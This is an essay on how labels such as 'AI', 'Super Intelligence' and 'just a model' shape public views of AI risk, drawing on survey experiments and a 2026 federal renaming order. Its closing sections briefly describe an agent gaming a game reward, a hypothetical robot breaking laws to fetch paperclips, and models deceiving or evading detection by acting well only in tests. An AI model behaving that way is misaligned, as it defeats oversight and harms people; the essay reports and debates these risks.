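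*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such language affects who people hold responsible. Participants read one of two similar stories. In one, a human artist used the AI as a tool, and in the other, the AI was an artist that acted independently. Participants who read about the AI artist assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. Judging from the published statistics, these shifts were roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. When participants divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the humans, the human artist's share fell by more, about 0.6 standard deviations.

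Epstein and colleagues found that human-like language moved responsibility from the person using the system to the person who built it, although the human artist still ranked as most responsible in both versions. This differs from critics' worry that such language lets everyone involved avoid blame. The finding suggests that people who hear about "agents" might be more willing to regulate developers than users, though an experiment about art can't establish that.

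In one story the AI made its own decisions, and in the other an artist operated it, so readers had good reason to assign responsibility differently. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the AI's behaviour from that of the language. What happens in a story can matter far more than its wording. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) varied the events, and average blame for the human fell from 88 points in one condition to 36 in another. This difference of 1.8 standard deviations is several times larger than the shifts in responsibility that Epstein and colleagues found. Blame for the AI rose from 49 to 68, while blame for the developer hardly changed.

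Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, came closer to isolating the effect of language. They invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two recommender systems or two health apps, and wrote two short pitches for each product. The human-like pitch used one of four kinds of language: verbs of thinking ("know", "decide"), verbs of independent action ("monitor", "choose"), biological metaphors such as "neurons", or verbs of communication ("tell"). The plain pitch avoided all four. Each participant saw one product of a pair with its human-like pitch and the other with its plain pitch, and chose which they would trust more or expect to give better output.

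Across 954 participants in two studies, human-like pitches had no overall advantage. Verbs of thinking helped a little in the first study. When people said which recommender system or personal assistant they would trust for themselves, 363 of 642 choices (57%) went to the human-like pitch. But each product in that study always came with the same kind of language, so the effect could depend on the products. Inie and colleagues therefore swapped the kinds of language between products in the second study, and concluded that the combination of product and language matters more than human-like language alone. Participants mostly gave other reasons for their choices, such as how much was at stake if the product failed.

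This weakens a common argument for avoiding the term "AI". Emily Tucker, who directs a privacy centre at Georgetown Law, decided in 2022 to stop using it, partly because the public might assume such technologies are more capable than they are. Langer and colleagues' ratings give that worry some support, since "artificial intelligence" sounded more competent than "algorithm" or "automated system", but "computer program" and "computer" scored at least as high.

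Presenting a system as human-like may affect what people think it is more than whether they trust it. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly than the other groups that language models have mental capacities, such as intentions and memory. This could matter for risk perception, because it is easier to imagine losing control of a machine that has intentions. However, a video contains many more cues than a name, so changing only the name may have a smaller effect.

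### Reading about extinction

In a separate dispute, some researchers argue that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risks, another about immediate risks, and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts differed in subject but not in tone.

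Participants judged what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. Reading about existential risk raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing them. All groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

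One result from the second experiment, however, fits the distraction argument, which holds that losing a job to AI may seem minor after reading about the end of humanity. Reading about extinction lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a slight rise of 0.11 points. Its margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 0.2 points, but not 0.42. A small distraction effect is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least right after reading five headlines.

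The experiments can't rule out distraction in institutions. Ministers have a limited number of advisers and research funders have limited money, so a new priority can displace an old one even if nobody becomes less worried about the old one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open the possibility of effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

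Hoes and Gilardi also varied content, so their results do not measure the effect of a label. A headline about extinction describes a different danger from one about biased software, and readers should react differently. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also varied content in their message tests. They argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Both kinds of campaign could use the word "AI" throughout.

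### "AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence"

No published experiment seems to describe one system, randomly label it "AI", "advanced AI", "AGI" or "superintelligence", and measure perceived risk or support for regulation. This comparison matters most for debates about advanced AI, and the available studies are poor substitutes for it.

The closest polls differ in both term and sample. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers adults' views of "advanced AI", while the firm's 2026 poll asked registered voters about "superintelligent AI". Any difference between their results could come from the term, the sample or the events of the year between them.

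Other researchers have mixed terms within one questionnaire. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. The questions mention "robots/AIs", "AI systems", "LLMs" and "chatbots", and the researchers argue that this variety makes their research more robust. That argument would be good if participants had received the terms at random, but each question has its own fixed term, so nobody can tell whether an unusual answer reflects the question or the word. Langer and colleagues' results suggest that the word sometimes matters.

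Studies of "AI labels" on news and images test the effect of telling readers who or what made the content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that effect, along with limited broader effects. Calling the same machine "AGI" instead of "AI", by contrast, may change readers' impression of it without giving them any new facts.

The missing experiment would be inexpensive, but its description of the system has to fit every name being tested. Few readers would believe a text that called a credit scorer a superintelligence, and their answers would partly measure disbelief. The description could be of an AI that outperforms experts at nearly all intellectual work, since writers might plausibly use any of the four names for it. Researchers could give half the participants only the name and the other half the name with a full description, to test the prediction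 that label effects shrink once people know what a system does. They would also need to ask separately how likely and how severe the harm is, and to contact the same people again some weeks later.

### "Global warming" and "climate change"

Climate researchers have run this kind of experiment on "global warming" and "climate change", and found that a term's effect can depend on the reader's political party. In the early 2000s, the Republican pollster Frank Luntz had advised politicians to say "climate change" because it sounded less frightening. In *Global Warming vs. Climate Change, Taxes vs. Prices* (2011), Ana Villar and Jon Krosnick randomly assigned the terms in a national survey, and Americans as a whole rated the two equally serious. But Republicans rated "climate change" more serious and Democrats rated "global warming" more serious, so the two effects roughly cancelled out in the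 average.

Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz asked people whether they thought the phenomenon was really happening, calling it either "climate change" or "global warming". Among Republicans, 60% said yes to "climate change" and 44% to "global warming", while about 86% of Democrats said yes to either. The choice of label therefore changed the gap between the parties from about 26 points to about 42, almost entirely by changing Republicans' answers.

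The effect on policy support seems more fragile. In a 2012 survey experiment, Schuldt and colleagues found that the term "global warming" lowered Republicans' support for limiting greenhouse gases when the policy question came directly after the question about whether warming exists. The effect disappeared when a question about scientific consensus came in between.

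## The US government's renaming of AI as "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Trump changed the name because he thought it sounded fake, whereas Luntz had wanted politicians to rename a contested subject because its name sounded too frightening. The order defines the new term as whatever the existing statutory definition of AI covers, so the legal meaning has not changed.

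That makes the case a rough test of a label effect. But Trump changed the name for the whole federal government at once, so no randomly chosen group kept the old name for comparison. The change also came during a busy autumn for AI news, which could also have affected how people saw the risks.

### From a complaint to an order

At an AI summit in July 2025, Trump called the term "artificial intelligence" "too artificial" and asked for a new name, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. He announced his choice on 22 September 2026, the day he spoke to the UN General Assembly, according to Josephine Walker's (2026) *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*.

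Trump then held an online poll, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Followers of his account on Truth Social, the social network he founded, could choose "super intelligence" or "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes were for "super intelligence". The order cites no other consultation. The voters had chosen to follow Trump and then chosen to vote, so they weren't a random sample, and the large number of votes doesn't make the result representative of the public. They also had no option to keep "artificial intelligence", so the result doesn't show whether his followers wanted a change.

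The order's stated reason for the change is that frontier systems no longer merely "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and have gone far beyond what people had in mind when they first used the term "artificial intelligence" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). According to Stanciuc, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking.

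The historical part of this argument is doubtful, because the 1955 Dartmouth proposal already aimed at machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence and improve themselves. Few systems in 2026 exceed that goal, though some have come much closer to it than any built in McCarthy's lifetime.

The order's reasons for the new name also don't fit its definition, because they concern the most capable systems, while the definition covers everything that counts as AI under 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). A spam filter therefore counts as Super Intelligence, even though it automates one narrow task and the order contrasts such automation with the new era.

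### What the order leaves alone

Agencies must make the change only "to the maximum extent permitted by law", and the order exempts much existing text. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley, sets out the exemptions.

| Text | Name to use |
|---|---|
| New federal letters, press releases, websites, reports and policy documents | Super Intelligence |
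| Federal statutes | Artificial intelligence, unless Congress amends them |
| Existing federal regulations, contracts and grants | Artificial intelligence, unless someone amends them |
| State laws, company policies and international standards | Whatever their authors choose |

One clause goes beyond style. According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), which tracks how the government carries out the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting". It is unclear what this means in practice. An agency can hardly refuse to acknowledge a term in the statutes it administers, so "applicable" probably has to exclude many settings.

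The change could cause some trouble for companies. In *AI by any other name?*, the privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey describes the problem as managing two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in all. If a company sells screening software to a federal agency, for example, the tender may call it SI while the company's own policy and its supplier's questionnaire call it AI. A compliance officer who searches the files for "AI" would then miss the tender.

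Even within the government, "SI" and "AI" don't have exactly the same definition. The order uses the definition in section 9401(3), while the budget office's memorandum still uses the one in section 238(g). An agency may therefore call a system SI on its website under one definition and test it as "high-impact" AI under the other.

A new legal definition may follow. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose legislation defining Super Intelligence, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. There was no public sign of the proposal by early December, but Kratsios had to submit it only to the president, so he may have met the deadline privately.

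The proposal could change the law as well as the name. If Congress only replaced the term in section 9401(3), the law would cover the same systems as before. If it instead adopted a definition that fitted the order's stated reasons, the new term would apply only to frontier systems, and statutes that used it would no longer cover credit scorers and spam filters. Wiley expects any changes to affect laws such as the CHIPS and Science Act and the authorisations for federal AI research and standards. Those laws mostly fund and coordinate work, so a narrower definition would probably affect grants before it affected safety duties.

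### How far the name has spread

The government was slow to follow its own order, but then changed quickly. On 2 October, Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on AI.gov, the site for the president's AI strategy. By 29 October the site was titled "SI.gov" and did not use "AI" at all. In the same period, the White House menu changed from "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI", though one "AI.Gov" link remained.

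The White House fact sheet on the order also applies the new name retroactively, referring to the previous administration's "SI policies", although nobody in that administration called them that. Anyone who later searches federal documents to see how officials talked about AI in 2023 will have to account for this renaming.

Other departments have issued their own instructions. A State Department cable extended the wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but kept the old term in legal language and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary AI standards, posted a notice that it was working to adopt "super intelligence" in its communications. NIST has a harder job than most agencies because it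 works with companies and standards bodies abroad that still use "AI". Wiley warns that federal terminology could diverge from international standards and state law.

Agencies were still using both terms in December. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an AI supply chain initiative, described it as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but then used "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects had "AI" in their names. This looks more like the ordinary difficulty of renaming things than defiance. The order set no deadline for agencies to finish, and replacing "AI" in the project name Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization would break its acronym, MAESTRO.

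Outside the executive branch, politicians have resisted the new name. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on 30 September under which state agencies keep the term "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government uses. In December, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that Congress would not call AI "SI" from the next year, except for leading models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu can't speak for Congress, but his exception reserves the term for the meaning that researchers give it.

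Some executives have adopted the name voluntarily. Within a day, Michael Dell of Dell Technologies used "Super Intelligence" in the heading of a product post, and Elon Musk wrote of "Super Intelligence (fka [formerly known as] AI)". The news media have mostly not adopted it. When Trump used "SI" in a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on 8 November, the interviewer kept saying "AI". Trump has asked when *The Wall Street Journal* will switch and has called people who still use the old term "the enemy".

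### One sentence under two meanings

Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes Trump's name change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Researchers and many people in the industry reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than the best humans, which excludes ordinary AI such as spam filters. In a recent warning that Giella quotes, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

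Roll Call reported the Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September, one day after Trump announced "Super Intelligence" as his new name for AI in general. Readers could therefore take the sentence "Congress should ban superintelligence" as a call to ban all AI or only the systems the bill covers, depending on which meaning they have in mind.

| System | Researchers' meaning | Administration's meaning | The bill's test of outperforming people in "most domains or tasks" |
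|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Credit scorer | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Leading public chatbot | Allowed | Banned | Arguable |
| AI far beyond the best humans | Banned | Banned, if it has human-defined objectives | Banned |

The condition in the last row comes from the wording of section 9401(3). Under a strict reading, the official term covers spam filters but excludes a machine that far exceeds human ability and pursues goals nobody gave it.

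A supporter of the ban who uses the word in the researchers' sense wants to stop a kind of machine that most people have never used. A reader who has learned the government's sense will think the supporter also wants to abolish email filtering and medical image analysis. An opponent of the bill could exploit this confusion without misstating the official terminology.

The ambiguity also works against the administration. On 6 November Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". As the government uses the term, he was supporting the AI industry, but as researchers use it, he was supporting building machines that far surpass humanity, which most voters in Bryson Gillette's September poll opposed.

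Capital letters and a space are supposed to distinguish the government's "Super Intelligence" from "superintelligence", but they can't be heard in speech and don't work very well in print either. Giella first describes the order as a switch to "SI or superintelligence" and explains only later that the official term has two words. The summary at the top of Dickey's article also uses the one-word form for the government's term. Both are careful accounts by people who had the order in front of them, so casual readers are unlikely to do better.

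A court would have less trouble, because a bill can define its own terms and the Sanders-Casar bill does. The confusion mainly affects headlines, speeches and polls, but it also leaves federal officials without a convenient word for AI far beyond human ability. If someone at NIST writes a warning about "superintelligence", a colleague may think it means AI in general, and "superintelligent SI" is accurate but awkward. Officials can describe the capability they mean, which may make their warnings clearer, but a description is harder to put in a title or search for.

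### Impressive or dangerous?

The administration expects the name to make AI sound impressive. The order uses the phrase "limitless opportunities", and the White House has used the name for a children's competition to explore the technology, which suggests officials did not expect it to frighten parents. Dell's product post suggests that the company expects customers to like the name too. If "super" makes AI sound more useful, people may also judge it safer and see less need for strict rules.

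Slovic's work on dread suggests the opposite, because "super" implies power that people may not be able to control. "Artificial" may have been reassuring because it sounds fake, which was Trump's complaint. He seemed to hear both meanings when he praised the new name in early December, saying "It's not artificial, it's super," but adding that it might sometimes be "too super" and calling for a little caution.

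These predictions conflict less than they appear to, because a name can make a machine seem both more useful and more dangerous. A reader might expect more medical breakthroughs from Super Intelligence than from AI, and also think a disaster more likely. A pollster who asked only "How concerned are you?" would measure the net effect of these two changes and could easily find no difference.

The effect could also fade. People who see the term on a page about tax forms may decide it's just the government's word for software. The official name would then be harmless, but people might take warnings about superintelligence in the researchers' sense somewhat less seriously. For anyone worried about very advanced AI, this seems more serious than a brief change in how people feel about chatbots. It would also take longer to appear, and it is only a guess so far.

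Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. But Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, told Giella that the term recognises a shift already under way from specialised algorithms to more versatile systems. Schwartz (2026), in *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, also found disagreement over whether the industry needed a new name. These judgements are mostly about whether the name fits the technology, and they don't settle whether it persuades people.

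### Why before-and-after polls are weak evidence

No pollster seems to have asked comparable groups of Americans the same question under both names. The large polls of September 2026 used the term "AI", so they can serve only as a baseline. AP-NORC surveyed people on 24–28 September, after Trump had announced the name and before he signed the order, and Quinnipiac published its poll the day after the signing. If the pollsters ask again next year and find more concern, the new name will be one of many possible reasons.

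Several other possible reasons for greater worry about AI date from the week of the executive order. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the administration unveiled an accord with AI companies alongside the order, and that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with companies instead of regulating them. People in industry and government were also calling for a pause in the most advanced development. The midterm elections followed. Someone who became more worried about AI that autumn may have been reacting to any of these events, and may never have noticed what a federal website called the technology.

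A comparison with another country would help a little in isolating the effect of the renaming. Suppose the share of people who are worried about AI rises from 50% to 56% in the United States and from 48% to 52% in Canada. Subtracting the Canadian rise from the American one would remove the effect of news that both countries reacted to equally, leaving 2 points. But those 2 points would include the effects of the accord, the elections and everything else that was mainly American. Comparing California with other states would be worse, because Californians also read federal websites and hear the president.

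Internet search counts are also hard to interpret, because a person who searches for "super intelligence" may want to read about the order, the ban bill or machines that outthink people. A rise in searches would show that the term had attracted attention, but not whether the searchers were impressed, frightened or just confused about what the president had said.

Partisanship makes this harder to interpret. The choice between "global warming" and "climate change" changed Republicans' survey answers but hardly affected Democrats', even though no president had ordered anyone to use either term. "Super Intelligence" is much more closely tied to Trump, who has called people who use the old name his enemies. Many respondents will recognise it as his term, and their answers will partly reflect what they think of him. If the name reassured his supporters and alarmed his opponents by the same amount,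 the national average wouldn't change.

A survey experiment with three versions of one question could still separate these effects. The first version would ask how worried people are about "artificial intelligence", the second about "Super Intelligence", and the third about "Super Intelligence, the federal government's name for artificial intelligence". If the second version produced more worry than the first but the third did not, people had probably been picturing a more powerful machine, which is a reasonable response to the word. If the third also produced more worry, the cause would more likely be the sound of the name or its association with Trump, and comparing answers by party would help distinguish the two.

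Such an experiment needs a fairly large sample. With 1,000 people per version and about half of them worried, the difference between two versions has a standard error of √(0.25/1000 + 0.25/1000), or 2.2 percentage points, so researchers would want a gap of at least 4 or 5 points. If a third of the respondents are Republicans, the standard error among them is about 3.9 points, and the gap would have to be nearly 8 points. A gap as large as the 16 points between the two climate terms among Republicans would be obvious, but researchers could easily miss a 5-point gap with a sample of this size.

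## "Just a model": the case for deflationary descriptions and the replies

Calling a spam filter "Super Intelligence" makes it sound grander than it is. Phrases such as "just a model", "autocomplete" and "stochastic parrot" have the opposite effect, and many people who use them think the grand names are the misleading ones. A deflationary description can make at least four different claims, and some bear on risk more than others.

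| Claim | In one sentence | Bearing on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The software predicts the next piece of text. | Very little, since the text can do many things once other software acts on it |
| Mind | The software does not understand, believe or want anything. | Matters for how far to trust it, much less for how much harm it can do |
| Novelty | AI is a technology like electricity or print, and society can absorb it in similar ways. | A great deal, if true |
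| Responsibility | People and companies act, and software does not. | Points to who should prevent harm and pay for it, but not to how much harm to expect |

People can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A researcher who expects catastrophe can agree that a language model predicts text, and someone who thinks chatbots have beliefs can still consider them an ordinary technology.

### Text without a speaker

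The claim about mechanism is roughly true. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software around it picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In an agent, some of that text consists of commands that other software carries out.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) used a description of how language models work to argue that they don't understand language. It described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Bender and colleagues argued that a language pairs forms with meanings, and the training data contains only the forms. In their view, readers supply the meaning themselves, and when they read fluent text they automatically imagine a speaker with beliefs and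 intentions, even if there is none. Bender and colleagues discounted high scores on tests of understanding because other researchers had removed accidental clues from some of those tests and shown how much the models relied on them.

Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" and thought they were risky, partly because no one is accountable for what they write. People now use the phrase to suggest that there is nothing to worry about. Yet the paper describes several harms that don't require software to understand anything. In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook greeting, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and colleagues also warned that extremists could use GPT-3 to fill a message board with imaginary supporters, and that outsiders could extract personal information from a model's training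 data, more easily from larger models.

### The redescription fallacy

The inference from a system's mechanism to conclusions about its mind has drawn the most criticism from philosophers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses the term *redescription fallacy* for the argument that a system can't have some ability because its workings can also be described in simpler terms, such as "statistical calculations" or "next-token prediction". A piano can be described as hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. To be valid, the argument also needs evidence that such a system can't have the ability.

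In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for a person by looking up every reply in an enormous list that people wrote in advance. A language model that had merely memorised its answers would be much like that machine. Millière and Buckner don't conclude that language models understand, but they take the memorisation hypothesis seriously as the one to refute. They think researchers have to examine the insides of trained models, as well as their answers, to find out whether it is true.

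Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that a critic who wants to replace "it is reasoning" with "it predicts the next token" must show that the two explanations compete and that the token-prediction one is better. (Two of the four authors work at Google, which sells language models.)

A deflationary description of a system is often compatible with a higher-level one. A neuroscientist can explain why someone reached for a glass by describing nerve cells, without refuting the explanation that the person was thirsty. Similarly, completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a task in both text prediction and logic. A model that learns to predict such sentences may or may not learn some logic in the process.

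"It predicts the next token" is a simpler explanation than "it can keep track of what other people believe", but not clearly a better one. It fits every answer a model could give, right or wrong, so nobody can use it to work out which tasks the model will fail. The second explanation is easier to prove wrong but more useful, because it implies that the model will also do well on new tasks that involve tracking beliefs. This matters for safety because a company deciding whether to let an agent pay invoices needs to know whether it will pay fraudulent ones. "It predicts text" doesn't help the company find out, since it would be true in either case.

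Critics also cite the odd mistakes that models make. Many models couldn't count the letter r in "strawberry", but Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem of perception, because models receive words in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry". In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". Models gave the stock answer, that the surgeon is the mother, even in versions where the surgeon was a man. People make similar mistakes. Many answer two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

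Such mistakes are some evidence against an ability, but they don't rule it out. They are also poor grounds for calling a model harmless, because a system that does expert work and then fails in a way no expert would is harder to supervise than one that is weak throughout.

Grzankowski and colleagues end with what they call modest inflationism. They would allow that language models have beliefs and desires in a thin sense, meaning internal states that represent something and help to produce behaviour in the usual way, but they are much more cautious about consciousness. The weakest part of their case is that they treat the widespread habit of talking about chatbots as if they had minds as evidence, though they accept that other findings could defeat it. Bender and colleagues had already offered an explanation of that habit that doesn't require chatbots to have minds.

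Whether AI systems have minds may well remain an open question for a long time, but most judgements about risk can be made without answering it. A chess program can beat its opponent even if it wants to win only in a thin sense, or not at all.

### An ordinary technology

Of the deflationary claims, the novelty claim is the most useful for thinking about risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so a "normal" technology can still have enormous effects. They also expect AI's capabilities to keep growing.

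Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI capabilities to turn quickly into *power*, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. Many people who worry about superintelligence assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain power, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power. Their methods are mostly familiar from engineering and computer security. They include audits, monitoring, giving software only the access it needs, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a limit.

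Narayanan and Kapoor support their prediction of slow change with history and present practice. Factory owners needed nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to get much benefit from electricity, because they had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, and found that most still relied on regression and other decades-old techniques. Bad experiences help explain the caution. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

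The word "normal" has caused some of the same trouble as "Super Intelligence". A review on the legal site Jotwell praised the phrase "AI as normal technology" as worthy of a bumper sticker and expected it to lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Narayanan and Kapoor had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that by "normal" they didn't mean mundane or predictable. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but wouldn't have signalled their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception.

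*AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects to the reasoning rather than the word. It argues that AI could arrive gradually, and be continuous with earlier technologies, without being like them in the ways that matter. That seems logically right. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, only recommending that people treat AI as they have treated other powerful general-purpose technologies. But the recommendation is good only if AI responds to that treatment, which again depends on whether AI is like those technologies in the ways that matter.

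*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers.

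This comparison isn't very comforting either. A market price or an official statistic leaves out most of what it summarises, and the omissions can be disastrous. Farrell and colleagues cite central banks that reduced the economy to a few variables, gave little attention to housing, and missed the instability that led to the 2008 financial crisis. They write that thinking of AI as a cultural technology "increases rather than decreases" its potential impact. People controlled the earlier technologies, to the extent that they did, by building further institutions such as libel law, peer review and deposit insurance.

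Farrell and colleagues accept that someone may build artificial agents one day, but deny that large models are agents. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), which builds on their work, still calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The argument works better for models than for the systems that companies now build around them. A chatbot that summarises what people have written is comparable to a library catalogue, but some of the newer systems can also log in to websites and fill in forms, which a catalogue can't do.

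### Naming the people responsible

The claim about responsibility is partly a rule for writing. In *Artifice and Intelligence*, Tucker (2022) explains why the Georgetown privacy centre gave up the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Tucker argues that technology companies attached these names to products whose real novelty was applying a great deal of processing power to a great deal of data, and that "artificial intelligence" now serves mainly to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize". Tucker's evidence includes a FrameWorks Institute study in which members of the public talked about predictive algorithms as a kind of fortune-telling. They discussed the need for good data but didn't seem to realise that somebody had built the algorithm.

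The centre's staff now try to say how a technology works, admit what companies keep secret, name the company, and attribute actions to people. For example, they would write that states hire a company called ID.me, which uses a face-matching algorithm from Amazon, to check the identity of people applying for unemployment benefits, rather than that states use AI to do this. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects can see from the more specific description whom to complain to, which is probably the best practical argument for a deflationary vocabulary.

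Tucker and others also make the broader charge that talk of superintelligence oversells the industry's products and draws attention away from the harm they already do. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna develop the commercial part of this argument in *The AI Con* (2025). Their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, announced the book as an account of how technology leaders hope to make windfall profits by promising to replace workers with machines. Farrell and colleagues blame both optimists and pessimists for the story of superintelligent agents, which they say "actively distracts" from real problems and opportunities.

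There is good evidence that descriptions of AI are inflated. Safe Superintelligence won a huge valuation without a product, and what the US government calls "Super Intelligence" includes spam filters. But companies also gain from making their products sound modest, as Clearview tried to do when regulators objected to its software. A company can sensibly exaggerate its technology to investors and play it down to regulators, so neither kind of description is a reliable sign of honesty.

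The evidence of distraction is weaker, because Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of it among people who had just read about extinction. It may still happen in ministries and funding bodies, which can't pay for everything. Even if companies promote the idea of superintelligence for money, the idea could still be true. Their motive is a reason to check their claims, some of which will be correct.

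### From simple mechanism to low risk

When people say "it's just a model" to calm someone down, they seem to have an argument like this in mind:

1. A chatbot or agent works by predicting the next token.
2. Software that works this way doesn't understand or want anything.
3. Software that doesn't understand or want anything can't do serious harm.
4. So chatbots and agents pose little risk.

None of the writers above defends the whole argument, and Bender and colleagues plainly reject its conclusion. It is still worth examining step by step, because the phrase "just a model" leaves its steps unstated.

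The first premise is true but omits that developers also train models with reinforcement learning. Narayanan and Kapoor describe reinforcement learning aimed at a single objective over a long period as notorious for producing unintended behaviour. In their example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle the same area indefinitely, hitting targets for points, instead of finishing the race. A fuller account of the mechanism therefore gives more cause for concern than "it predicts text" does.

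The second premise depends on the redescription fallacy, unless someone adds evidence about what text predictors can't do. Even if Bender and colleagues are completely right about the mind, the argument fails because the third premise is false. Neither Australia's Robodebt program nor computer worms have understanding or goals, but Robodebt billed people for debts they didn't owe, and worms have done billions of dollars of damage.

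The third premise sounds more plausible if it is narrowed to the claim that software that wants nothing won't seek power for its own sake, which is the risk many people fear most. However, the danger to someone in the software's way depends on whether it keeps looking for a route to its target when blocked. Engineers can test for that behaviour without deciding whether it counts as wanting.

A deflationist can repair the argument by dropping mechanism and mind and talking about institutions instead:

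1. Software can do harm only through the access that people give it or fail to protect.
2. Organisations extend that access slowly, after the software has done well at less important work.
3. People can monitor the software and stop it before the damage becomes catastrophic.
4. So the risk of catastrophe from software that acts against its developers' intentions is manageable.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe something close to this. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, the owner will switch it off long before anybody puts it in charge of a factory.

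The repaired argument is much better. It doesn't mention tokens or understanding, and it would apply just as well to a conscious machine. It therefore no longer depends on the deflationary description, and the disagreement is about how organisations behave.

The second and third premises are the most open to dispute. A system that behaved well in tests and badly afterwards would get through the gradual process that the second premise relies on. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and note that people looking for deception can examine the system's internals. People who fear superintelligence reply that a sufficiently capable system would escape detection anyway. Competition could also make companies extend access faster than the second premise assumes.

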